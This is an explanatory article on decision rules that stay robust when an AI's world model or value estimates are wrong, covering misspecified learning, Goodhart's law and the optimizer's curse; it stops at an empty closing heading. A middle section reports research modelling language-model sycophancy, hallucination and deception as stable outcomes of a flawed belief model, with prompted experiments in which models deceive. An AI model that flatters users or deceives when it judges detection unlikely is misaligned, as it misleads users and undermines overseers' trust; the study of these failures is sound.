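# Decision rules that hold up when an AI is wrong about the world and about human values

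## What it means for a plan to survive errors in predictions and values

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on people's behalf chooses among actions using a model of how the world works and an estimate of what those people value. Both will contain errors, because the world is more complicated than any model of it and because people rarely state, or even know, exactly what they want. A decision rule is robust when it gives acceptable results despite such errors. Researchers disagree about which rules are robust and how much an agent must give up for robustness.

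### Expected utility and regret

The usual starting point is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the idea through a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how much the walker prefers it: 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet. The walker puts the chance of rain at 60%. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it yields 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. In general,

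EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, Pₐ(o) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The probabilities come from the agent's world model, its account of how its actions lead to outcomes. The utilities come from its values or, when it works for someone else, from its estimate of that person's values. The formula's only other input is the list of available acts, so a bad recommendation usually results from an error in the model or the values.

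Regret measures how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available in the true situation. If the walker takes the umbrella and the day stays dry, the regret is 10 − 5 = 5. If it rains, the regret is zero. Some regret is only bad luck. A walker who correctly puts the chance of rain at 60% and takes the umbrella has made no mistake, but won't need it on about four walks in ten.

### Five kinds of error

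The simplest mistake is a wrong probability. Suppose rain falls on only 30% of such days. Leaving the umbrella is then worth 7 on average and taking it is worth 5, so the walker who takes it loses an average of 2 units of utility per walk. But the size of the error doesn't reliably predict the loss. If the true figure had been 90%, the walker's estimate would have been just as far off, but taking the umbrella would still have been right, because it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 50%.

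A record of the weather will correct that mistake in time. Records help much less when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space, the set of possible worlds or world models that the agent considers at all. Someone who suspects that a friend's coin is biased might tally the tosses to estimate the bias. If the friend is secretly switching between two coins, no single bias is correct, and the tally may settle on a figure that describes neither coin. This case is called misspecification; when the truth lies inside the hypothesis space, the problem is realizable. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes misspecification from two milder conditions. Under risk, the agent has one probability distribution and does not know which outcome it will get. Under ambiguity, it has several candidate distributions and assumes that one of them is right.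 Under misspecification, all the candidates may be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, regard this as the normal condition of anyone who works with models, since models simplify on purpose.

Unawareness means that a possibility has not occurred to the agent at all, as opposed to seeming unlikely. A modeller who simplifies on purpose, by contrast, knows that something is missing. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, mention a person who compares careers carefully on several counts but does not think of health. Their longer example draws on Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist can release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and she considers two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. She does not think of the possibility that the moth might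 eat native plants and become a pest itself. In reality the moth did destroy the cactus, but other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly.

Better modelling reduces these gaps but does not close them. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) recalls an old difficulty in AI research, which is that nobody can list every condition an action's success depends on, or every consequence the action will have. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe. A model that tried to cover everything would need an extremely large amount of training data.

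An agent's values can be wrong even when its predictions are perfect. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. Dietterich notes that a car that took the words literally might break laws, injure pedestrians and even kill the people inside. A value error is a difference between the values an agent acts on and those of the people it acts for. It can be far less obvious than in this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the walker a second set of utilities: 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and carrying the umbrella, and 2 for wet. The order of preference and the chance of rain haven't changed, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. An agent that has learned which outcomes people prefer, but not how strongly, can still choose wrongly for them.

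Finally, an agent may have the right values but define them using concepts that its improved world model no longer contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. For example, a heating controller might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the controller replaces classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything definite.

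De Blanc also works through a smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. Most people would say it should still go to the right-hand end, but the original goal assigns utilities only to the four old positions. De Blanc searched for a translation between the two models that let each simulate the other as accurately as possible. His program found one that gave full utility to the right-hand end of the longer corridor and none to the other positions. He describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation to use on large models.

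In *Types of uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) separate ordinary uncertainty about which state of the world is the true one from uncertainty about how much the outcomes are worth, about what an act would bring about in a given state, and about whether the list of states is complete. In their view, these further kinds do not reduce to the ordinary one. The main decision rules differ on whether a single set of probabilities can still handle all of them.

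### Three plans for one valley

An invented example shows how errors in the model and errors in the values combine. An AI system manages a valley's water supply and has three plans. Plan A is a large irrigation scheme that everyone would welcome, but it floods the valley if the system's model of the river is wrong. Plan B is a smaller scheme that would work in almost any river conditions, but it drains a marsh that the system believes nobody minds losing. Plan C repairs the existing pipes. The numbers give each plan's utility to the valley's people, judged by what they really value.

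| Situation | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and values both right | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Only the model wrong | −1000 | 40 | 20 |
| Only the values wrong | 100 | −50 | 20 |
| Both wrong | −1000 | −50 | 20 |

Suppose the system has 99% confidence in its model and takes the stated values as certain, so only the top two rows count. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1000) = 89, compared with 59.8 for Plan B and 20 for Plan C. But A beats B only when confidence in the model is above about 96.3%. At 95%, A scores 45 and B scores 59. A system that reports 99% confidence when the evidence supports 95% will therefore choose the wrong plan, even by the standard of expected utility.

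The maxmin rule does not require the agent to settle on one confidence figure. The agent replaces its single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set. It calculates each plan's lowest expected utility over that set and picks the plan for which this value is highest. The value of a plan f is min E_p[u(f)], where the minimum is over every distribution p in the set. If the set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that the model is right, each plan's lowest value is its worst number in the top two rows, which is −1000 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. The agent picks B. If the values may be wrong too, all four rows count, B's worst number drops to −50, and the agent picks C. If only the values are in doubt, it picks A, which yields 100 either way.

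The width of the credal set also matters. If the values are again certain and confidence in the model lies between 97% and 99%, A's lowest expected utility is 67 and B's is 59.4, so even an agent that judges plans by their lowest expected utility chooses A, which can flood the valley. Judging plans by their largest possible regret still makes the choice depend on the range of cases considered. Over the top two rows, the largest regrets are 1,040 for A, 40 for B and 80 for C, which favours B. Over all four rows, B's largest regret rises to 150, and C has the smallest.

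Calling a plan "robust" therefore means little without specifying the range of errors and the standard for an acceptable result. If any result above zero is acceptable, A is robust to errors in the values, B to errors in the model, and C to both. If the standard is 50, none of the plans is robust to a wrong model, since even B yields only 40. Protecting against errors also means giving up some benefit if the model and the values turn out to be right. Under C, the valley would then go without 80 units.

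Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* defines robust AI as a system that stays safe and successful despite errors in the problem formulation and in its models, sensor failures, changes in the world, mistakes by human operators, breakdowns in human teams and cyberattacks. Anyone who defines robustness this way has to decide which errors to list. The statistician George Box, quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, thought that since all models are wrong, scientists should attend to the errors that matter: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad."

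Unawareness limits this exercise because nobody can write a row for a possibility they haven't thought of, and a row headed "something else" would have no numbers in it. Steele and Stefánsson argue that agents can still learn to recognize when surprises are more likely. An agent in such a situation might have reason to favor a plan like C, but it could not use the table to work out how strongly.

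In the valley example, it works badly to make the plan safe against a wrong model first and check the values afterwards. An agent that worries only about its model switches from A, which no value error in the table can harm, to B, which a value error turns into a loss. Doubt about values also does not always make an agent more cautious. With 95% confidence in the model and full confidence in the values, an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers B. If its confidence in the values falls to 80% and the two errors are independent, B's expected utility drops from 59 to 37.2 while A's stays at 45, so the agent prefers A, the plan that can flood the valley.

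### Early statements in AI alignment

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, this requirement appears in the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) has a section titled "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs", which mainly concerns errors by programmers, whose early systems would inevitably contain mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that reasons as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways, and that therefore lets people correct it. They discuss errors in the world model under a separate heading, on reliable design. Their example there is the problem of scoring a world by how much diamond it contains, when the goal defines diamond by its atomic structure and the agent's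 model of the world may not be written in terms of atoms.

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applied a similar idea to the researchers. He proposed that when they cannot settle a question about ethics or minds, they should adopt the assumption least likely to make them trust an alignment scheme that will fail. However, by his own analysis, the safer assumption was that future AI systems will have no minds, and he thought this left no workable methods, so he recommended the riskier assumption.

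*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), from the same institute as the 2014 agenda, explains more fully why the errors are unavoidable. Demski and Garrabrant observe that standard theories place the agent outside its environment, like a video-game player who can hold every possible version of the game in his head. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so it cannot store even one exact model of the world. This breaks the assumption of realizability, which is that the agent's initial beliefs give the true environment at least some probability. A number of theoretical guarantees depend on that assumption and fail without it.

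Demski and Garrabrant also discuss "robust delegation", the problem of how one agent can hand its goals to a more capable successor when it cannot write those goals out exactly. An agent that picks the option with the best score on an imperfect measure of what people want should expect that option to turn out worse than its score suggests, because a high score is partly noise. A Bayesian estimate can remove this bias by pulling extreme scores back towards typical ones. But they add that the estimate can be trusted only if realizability holds, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers, so a repair for faulty values can fail because of a faulty model of the world.

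## How a wrong model or a wrong value estimate leads to bad decisions

An agent whose hypothesis space leaves out the truth may grow more confident in a wrong answer as its data accumulate.

### When more data does not help

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to predict a coin of unknown bias. It assumes that every flip has the same chance of heads, independent of the other flips, and it starts by treating all possible biases as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

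(h + 1) / (n + 2).

If the coin has a fixed bias, this figure converges to it. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to a sequence with no fixed bias: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After 15 flips the agent has seen 5 heads, so it puts the chance of heads at 6/17, or about 35%. The next 16 flips are all heads. This raises its estimate to 22/33, or about 67%, but the next 32 flips are all tails.

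If the agent bets on whichever side it thinks is likelier, it loses the first 5 bets of the 16-head run, the first 11 of the 32-tail run and the first 21 of the 64-head run after that. It keeps losing about a third of its bets however long it watches. Many people would spot the pattern within a few runs, but this agent never can, because it gave the hypothesis of doubling runs a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by how well that hypothesis predicted the data.

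The same mistake can be nearly harmless. If heads and tails alternate, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads that converges to one half. The agent misses a predictable pattern but gets the long-run frequency right, which is enough for some decisions.

When every observation comes independently from one fixed distribution Q, a theorem that Berk proved in 1966 describes where beliefs end up. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis θ fits the truth:

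KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = E_Q[log(q(Y) / q_θ(Y))].

Here q(Y) is the true probability of an outcome Y, q_θ(Y) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the average weights each outcome by its true probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With enough data, a Bayesian agent's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, whether or not any of them is true.

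*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) describes an agent that observes flips of a fair coin but considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible values for the chance of heads. The agent ends up believing 0.6 because that value has the smallest divergence from the truth, about 0.020, compared with 0.087 for 0.3, 0.144 for 0.25 and 0.511 for 0.9. The odds against the other values grow exponentially with the number of flips. After 1,000 flips, the agent will almost always favour 0.6 over 0.3 by more than a billion to one, although both are wrong. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally badly, its beliefs swing for ever between near-certainty in one value and near-certainty in the other.

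A sensible modeller would notice that a coin landing heads half the time does not fit a bias of 0.6, and would try another model. *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, by Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, recommends this approach. It warns that small and seemingly irrelevant inaccuracies in a model can greatly change its conclusions, so it treats Bayesian inference as a way to find out what assumptions imply, and recommends revising them when the implications look wrong. This works well for the coin examples, but it helps much less when the agent's actions determine what it observes, because a wrong model can then predict every observation correctly.

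### Beliefs that the agent's own actions confirm

An agent that acts collects data only on the actions it takes. Its beliefs therefore settle on the hypotheses that fit best for those actions, and the beliefs in turn decide which actions it takes next. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined the resting points of this loop. Let σ be the agent's mix of actions, with σ(a) the share of the time it takes action a. The mix is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over the hypotheses such that:

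1. every action in the mix is optimal given μ;
2. μ gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise Σ σ(a) × KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a)), which is the divergence from the truth averaged over the actions the agent actually takes.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learning agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which, unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, does not require beliefs to be correct.

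Their 2026 chapter includes an example about overconfidence, which can be illustrated with small numbers. A worker's average output is (ability + effort) × return, and effort a costs a²/2. The worker's true ability is 1 and the true return is 2, so the best effort is 2. But he is certain that his ability is 3 and tries to learn only the return. If he begins with an effort of 2, his output averages 6. Since he believes that ability and effort add up to 5, he concludes that the return is 1.2. He cuts his effort to 1.2, output falls to 4.4, and his estimate of the return drops to about 1.05. The process settles at an effort of 1 and an estimated return of 1. He then expects an output of (3 + 1) × 1 = 4 and gets (1 + 1) × 2 = 4. Comparing his predictions with the results would not reveal his mistake, but he earns 3.5 after costs when he could earn 4.

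A misspecified model can still lead to the best choice if it is right about the quantity the decision depends on. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a progressive income tax and wrongly believes that the tax rate on an extra unit of income (the marginal rate) is the same at every income. Her best effort depends on the expected marginal rate at her own income. If she fits a straight line with an intercept to her tax bills, she gets that rate right and chooses the best effort. If she assumes that tax is proportional to income, she mistakes her average rate for her marginal rate and works too much.

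A wrong model can keep a decision-maker from ever settling on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price only 20. But his model does not allow demand to fall as steeply as it really does. While he charges 2, his best-fitting model predicts that he would sell 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so he raises the price. While he charges 10, every best-fitting model predicts more revenue at the low price, so he lowers it again and keeps switching. In the only equilibrium, he charges 10 about one time in 36.

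In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) study the largest set of actions in which each action is optimal under some belief that best fits the results of play within the set. They show that every action an agent takes infinitely often belongs to this set, but the set can also contain actions that no learner persists in.

An agent can settle on a bad decision even when its model has the correct form. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that knows outcomes follow y = α + βx + noise and has to learn α and β while choosing x. For example, an advertiser sets a budget x and observes sales y. As her beliefs settle, so does her budget, and from a single budget she can learn the value of α + βx at that budget but not α and β separately. Under mild conditions, mainly that her choice varies smoothly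 with her beliefs, she almost never learns the true values. She ends up predicting sales correctly at a budget that is not the best one. The paper applies this result to automated systems that maximise each period's payoff, including AI agents that have been delegated a recurring decision. The result does not cover agents that plan ahead and give up some immediate payoff to experiment, which a companion paper treats.

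### Epistemic traps in language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive. It argues that such behaviour can be optimal for an agent with a misspecified model, so better rewards alone may not remove it.

Their model of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, has a chatbot that can agree with a false statement or correct it. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The chatbot's hypotheses contain only one number, θ. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and that correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot conceive of users who like both responses or neither. If it agrees a share π of the time, its best-fitting estimate is

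θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H),

and it agrees whenever θ* is above one half.

Suppose users approve of 90% of corrections and 60% of agreements. A chatbot that always agrees sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, and infers that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time. It keeps agreeing. It would discover its mistake only if it corrected users more than a fifth of the time for some other reason. The long-run outcomes depend on which approval rates exceed one half:

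| Approval rates | Chatbot with the one-number model | Chatbot with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above 50%, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Correcting above 50%, agreeing below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 50% | Can settle on either | Picks the one with more approval |
| Both below 50% | Switches back and forth | Picks the one with more approval |

The misspecified chatbot is therefore guaranteed to be honest only if users prefer corrections and also disapprove of agreement more often than not. Xu and colleagues get the same result for hallucination by replacing agreement with fluency and correction with accuracy.

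Their model of deception concerns risk. An agent can act honestly for a certain payoff V_H, or deceive and receive V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone catches it, where V_S > V_H > V_F. Deception pays when the chance of being caught is below

p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

The agent's hypotheses about the chance of being caught cover only a fixed interval. The theorem assumes that the true chance is above p_critical, so honesty is the better choice. If the whole interval lies below p_critical, the agent deceives forever. Being caught pushes its estimate up to the top of the interval, which is still too low to deter it. If the whole interval lies above p_critical, the agent is honest. In both cases the exact true chance makes no difference.

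If the interval contains values on both sides of p_critical, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not. Deception remains rationalizable, however, because an honest agent never collects evidence about how risky it is. Xu and colleagues call this brittle alignment. Their description is somewhat too pessimistic for an ideal Bayesian, who would learn from each attempt and give up deception after finitely many tries. But if the true chance falls below p_critical, deception becomes an equilibrium for this agent.

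Xu and colleagues tested both models in more than 30,000 trials on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They put the last ten actions and rewards in each prompt and, without retraining the language models, treated their responses to this history as a stand-in for learning.

In the sycophancy test, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model had to choose between "AGREE" and "CORRECT" to maximise a satisfaction score. The researchers varied the approval rates for the two answers over a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. The results resembled the table above. The models were almost always honest when only honesty had a high approval rate, and almost always sycophantic when only agreement did. When both rates were high, the results varied widely between runs, and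 when both were low, the models switched answers most often.

This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits a much simpler habit of repeating whatever just earned a reward and switching after a failure. And with a memory of only ten steps, even a learner with a correct model would often fail to tell a 90% approval rate from a 60% one, so the test cannot show that the language models had the one-number model.

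In the deception test, the payoffs were 100 for undetected deception, −100 for being caught and 10 for honesty, so deception had the higher expected payoff only when the chance of being caught was below 0.45 (p_critical). The true chance of being caught ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Three prompts were meant to produce the three kinds of agent. The "overconfident" models deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. The "pessimistic" models almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with the mixed prompt deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely above 0.45.

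These prompts did more than limit beliefs. The overconfident prompt cast the model as a hacker who puts the risk below 10% and told it that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt included the sentence "Safety is your highest priority", which changes the agent's goal as well as its beliefs. The results therefore show that language models follow such instructions despite ten steps of contrary evidence. They are weak evidence about whether a model without such instructions would get stuck.

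Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than the size of its rewards, but their formula does not support so strong a claim, because the rewards determine p_critical. The agent that cannot put the risk of capture above 10% values deception, at that limit, at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and honesty at 10. Once experience had raised its estimate to 10%, a reward for honesty above 80 or a penalty for capture above 800 would make honesty look better. Only an agent certain of escaping would ignore every penalty. Rewards also matter in the sycophancy model, where the hypotheses are fixed and the approval rates decide the outcome. The deception theorem shows only that raising the chance of capture will not deter an agent that cannot learn that the chance has risen.

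The proposed remedy is to build agents that cannot represent the dangerous belief, for example by setting a minimum for their estimates of the risk of failure. In effect, this deliberately makes the agent's model err on the safe side. The designers must know in advance which side is safe, and the agent will pass up good opportunities when the risk is low. The experiments tested the idea only through prompts.

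### Why a good proxy fails in extreme cases

Value errors often enter through measurement, because people rarely have a direct measure of what they want and use a proxy instead, such as approval ratings for helpfulness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it doesn't preserve the true objective's order of preference. Once a proxy becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

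A proxy that works in ordinary cases can fail under heavy optimisation. Suppose a water manager uses a gauge to choose among irrigation schedules whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The gauge is accurate for 999 schedules in 1,000, but adds a random error between 100 and 10,000 for the remaining one. If the manager compares ten schedules and chooses the one with the highest reading, it will be worth about 9 on average, because the gauge has probably measured all ten correctly. If he compares 10,000, the gauge will misread about ten, and he will choose one of those. That schedule will be worth about 5 on average, no better than a random pick. If the gauge malfunctions only when a schedule floods it, and flooding makes a schedule worthless, his choice from the 10,000 will be worth nothing.

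Ordinary noise also makes the top-scoring option look better than it is (the optimizer's curse), but that option can still be a good choice. The damage is worse when extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes. Optimising the proxy stays useful when very large values of the true goal are more common than very large errors, so that the goal has the heavier tail. As the tail of the errors grows heavier by comparison, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Earlier work mostly assumed that the errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when both tails are light. It also constructs a case with a light-tailed goal and heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimisation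 does harm.

### How accurate a proxy has to be

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how strict a test of an agent's values must be to rule out disaster. Let f(x) be the value of a state of the world x to humans and g(x) its value to the agent. The researchers cannot make g equal to f, but they can guarantee that g passes some test of similarity to f before they let the agent optimise.

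In this definition, an optimiser starts with a probability distribution that covers all states and shifts it according to its power k. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is as high as possible. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × g(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent's values are η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the expected value of f is at or below η in the limit. They are catastrophic if that limit is always the lowest possible value of f.

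The first theorem assumes a finite number of states, |X|, and values between 0 and 1. The test guarantees that f and g differ in at most a share β of the states. If humans do not value all states equally and consider none of them perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|, meaning that the test allows g to be wrong about at least one state. The proof constructs such a g by giving the worst state a value of 1 and keeping f's values for the rest.

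Cross and colleagues show how one wrong value can lead to bad decisions, using an example with two trains and two switches. The four possible outcomes have human values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with equal probabilities, the expected human value is 0.5. It falls to about 0.26 at optimisation strength k = 10 and to 0.006 at k = 50. With 20 switches there would be over a million states, and one wrong value among them could be enough to cause the same failure. Humans who regard more states as perfect have slightly more protection. If m states are perfect and the human value function f takes at least three different values, the agent's value function g must contain at least m + 1 errors to be catastrophic.

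The result is worse in a continuous world, where states are points in [0,1]ⁿ and both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. Here g passes the test if the probability that it differs from f by more than α on a randomly sampled state is less than β. For every f, and for any α and β above zero, some catastrophic g passes. One such g is f with a spike added at the worst state, thin enough that sampling will almost never find it.

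Their last theorem concerns an agent that cares about everything humans care about but makes different trade-offs. Human value and the agent's values both depend on the same list of attributes, and more of any attribute is always better. The theorem assumes that the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible combinations from which no attribute can increase without another falling. An η-catastrophic g exists exactly when humans value some point on this frontier at η or less. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. A complete catastrophe requires the worst state for humans to lie on the frontier, which happens only when the feasible set is oddly shaped.

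These results depend on several assumptions. The tests for the finite and continuous worlds limit how often the agent's values are wrong, but not how wrong they are in the worst case. If g were within ε of f in every state, maximising g would lose at most 2ε of value, because g could overrate the chosen state by ε and underrate the best one by ε. However, nobody knows how to check every state. Cross and colleagues note that a test concentrated on the single worst state would rule out complete catastrophe but would still admit an η-catastrophic g for every η above zero. The attributes theorem allows the agent to have any trade-offs, however strange.

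The theorems also let optimising power go to infinity, so the agent can find the spike and bring about exactly that state. A real agent with limited power or a faulty world model might never reach it. Most important, the theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spike as unnatural. They suspect that training favours simpler functions, but their framework assigns no probabilities to the different versions of g. The results therefore don't provide an estimate of the danger, but they are good evidence against treating a high rate of agreement as a guarantee, and they give some reason to limit optimisation, which is the remedy Cross and colleagues favour.

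### Learning values through a wrong model of the world

A wrong model and a wrong value estimate become hard to separate when an agent has to infer what people want from their behavior. In the sycophantic chatbot example, users liked corrections more than agreement, and the chatbot's approval data were accurate. It still estimated that users disliked corrections, because its model linked the two approval rates. It then stopped correcting people, so further feedback could not correct this estimate.

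A wrong model of the physical world can mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose the AI system that manages the valley's water tries to infer how much some farmers want from how much they take. They want 10 units, but their canal leaks and delivers only a fifth of what the system releases. The system's model leaves out the leak. When it releases 20 units, the farmers receive 4 and use them all, so the system concludes that they wanted 4. Next season it releases 4, they receive 0.8, and it concludes that demand has fallen. A model that included leaks would explain both seasons, and the system would release 50 units so that 10 arrived. Without one, the system mistakes the leak for a fall in demand and keeps cutting the supply as it tries to match what the farmers want.

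Better data on the farmers' behaviour would not fix this, because the system misinterprets that behaviour. Models of people have the same problem. Cross and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of an agent who may be irrational. A learner therefore needs assumptions about how people make mistakes as well, and those can be wrong. A value error can also hide a model error. A system that gives no weight to a marsh has no reason to measure the water there, so it will not discover that its model of the marsh is wrong.

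## The case for expected utility with all uncertainty counted

Defenders of expected utility accept that agents act on wrong models and wrong value estimates. Their answer is that an agent with doubts about its model is simply more uncertain than the model alone implies, so the doubts belong in its probabilities. The agent can then keep the rule it already has and choose the action with the highest expected utility. If it takes several models M seriously, the probability of an outcome o after an action a is

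P(o | a) = Σ P(M) × P(o | a, M).

Doubts about values enter in the same way, as a probability for each candidate set of values.

In the valley example, a system with 99% confidence in its river model chose Plan A, the large scheme that floods the valley if the model is wrong. Suppose the system also assigns a 20% chance to being overconfident, in which case models like this one are right only 75% of the time. Its overall confidence is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 94.2%. Plan A now has an expected utility of 36.2, and Plan B, the smaller scheme, has 58.8. The system switches to Plan B, so counting the extra uncertainty makes it more cautious without a new decision rule.

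For a single choice, only the averaged probability of each outcome matters. A coin that is certainly fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of heads on the first flip, and a Bayesian will bet on either at the same odds. The two beliefs differ in what the agent learns from the flip. After one head, the probability of another stays at 50% for the fair coin and rises to 2/3 for the other, by Laplace's rule.

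### The optimizer's curse

An agent that compares many options needs to doubt its estimates even when they are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so she overestimates the value of her choice by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

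The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their article that had made the disappointment seem to shrink too fast. When the true values lie 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as the article had reported. When they lie 2 apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05. The article's figure of 0.85 for identical options was right.

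Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose an option's true value μ comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate V equals μ plus a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given V is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²).

Collecting the terms in μ gives another normal distribution, with the mean

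m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. This share is smaller when the estimate is noisier, so the correction pulls the estimate further towards m. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 1 if the error's standard deviation is 1, and to 0.2 if the standard deviation is 3.

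If every estimate is equally noisy and the options share a prior, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it. A statistician's 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, notes that the curse is over-optimism about a choice, which may still be the best one available. But when some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the order. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but its label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the reader generated the nine labels at random, the highest was 60, so anyone who trusted it would have chosen a box of 45 coins over the box of 50.

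After the correction, the agent should no longer expect to be disappointed. It chooses using its estimates, and each corrected value is the average true value given those same estimates. So whichever option it picks, the corrected value is right on average over problems that match the prior. It can still be wrong for a particular problem. In the example with three worthless options, a prior with variance 1 halves the highest estimate from 0.85 to about 0.42, which is still too high.

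An AI that plans with its own world model is exposed to the winner's curse because it uses the same model to choose a policy and to predict how well that policy will do. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that, in one case, the fitted model predicts a gain for the selected policy even though no policy achieves any. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two versions of the winner's curse from regret and finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective.

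### Axioms, sure losses and dominated policies

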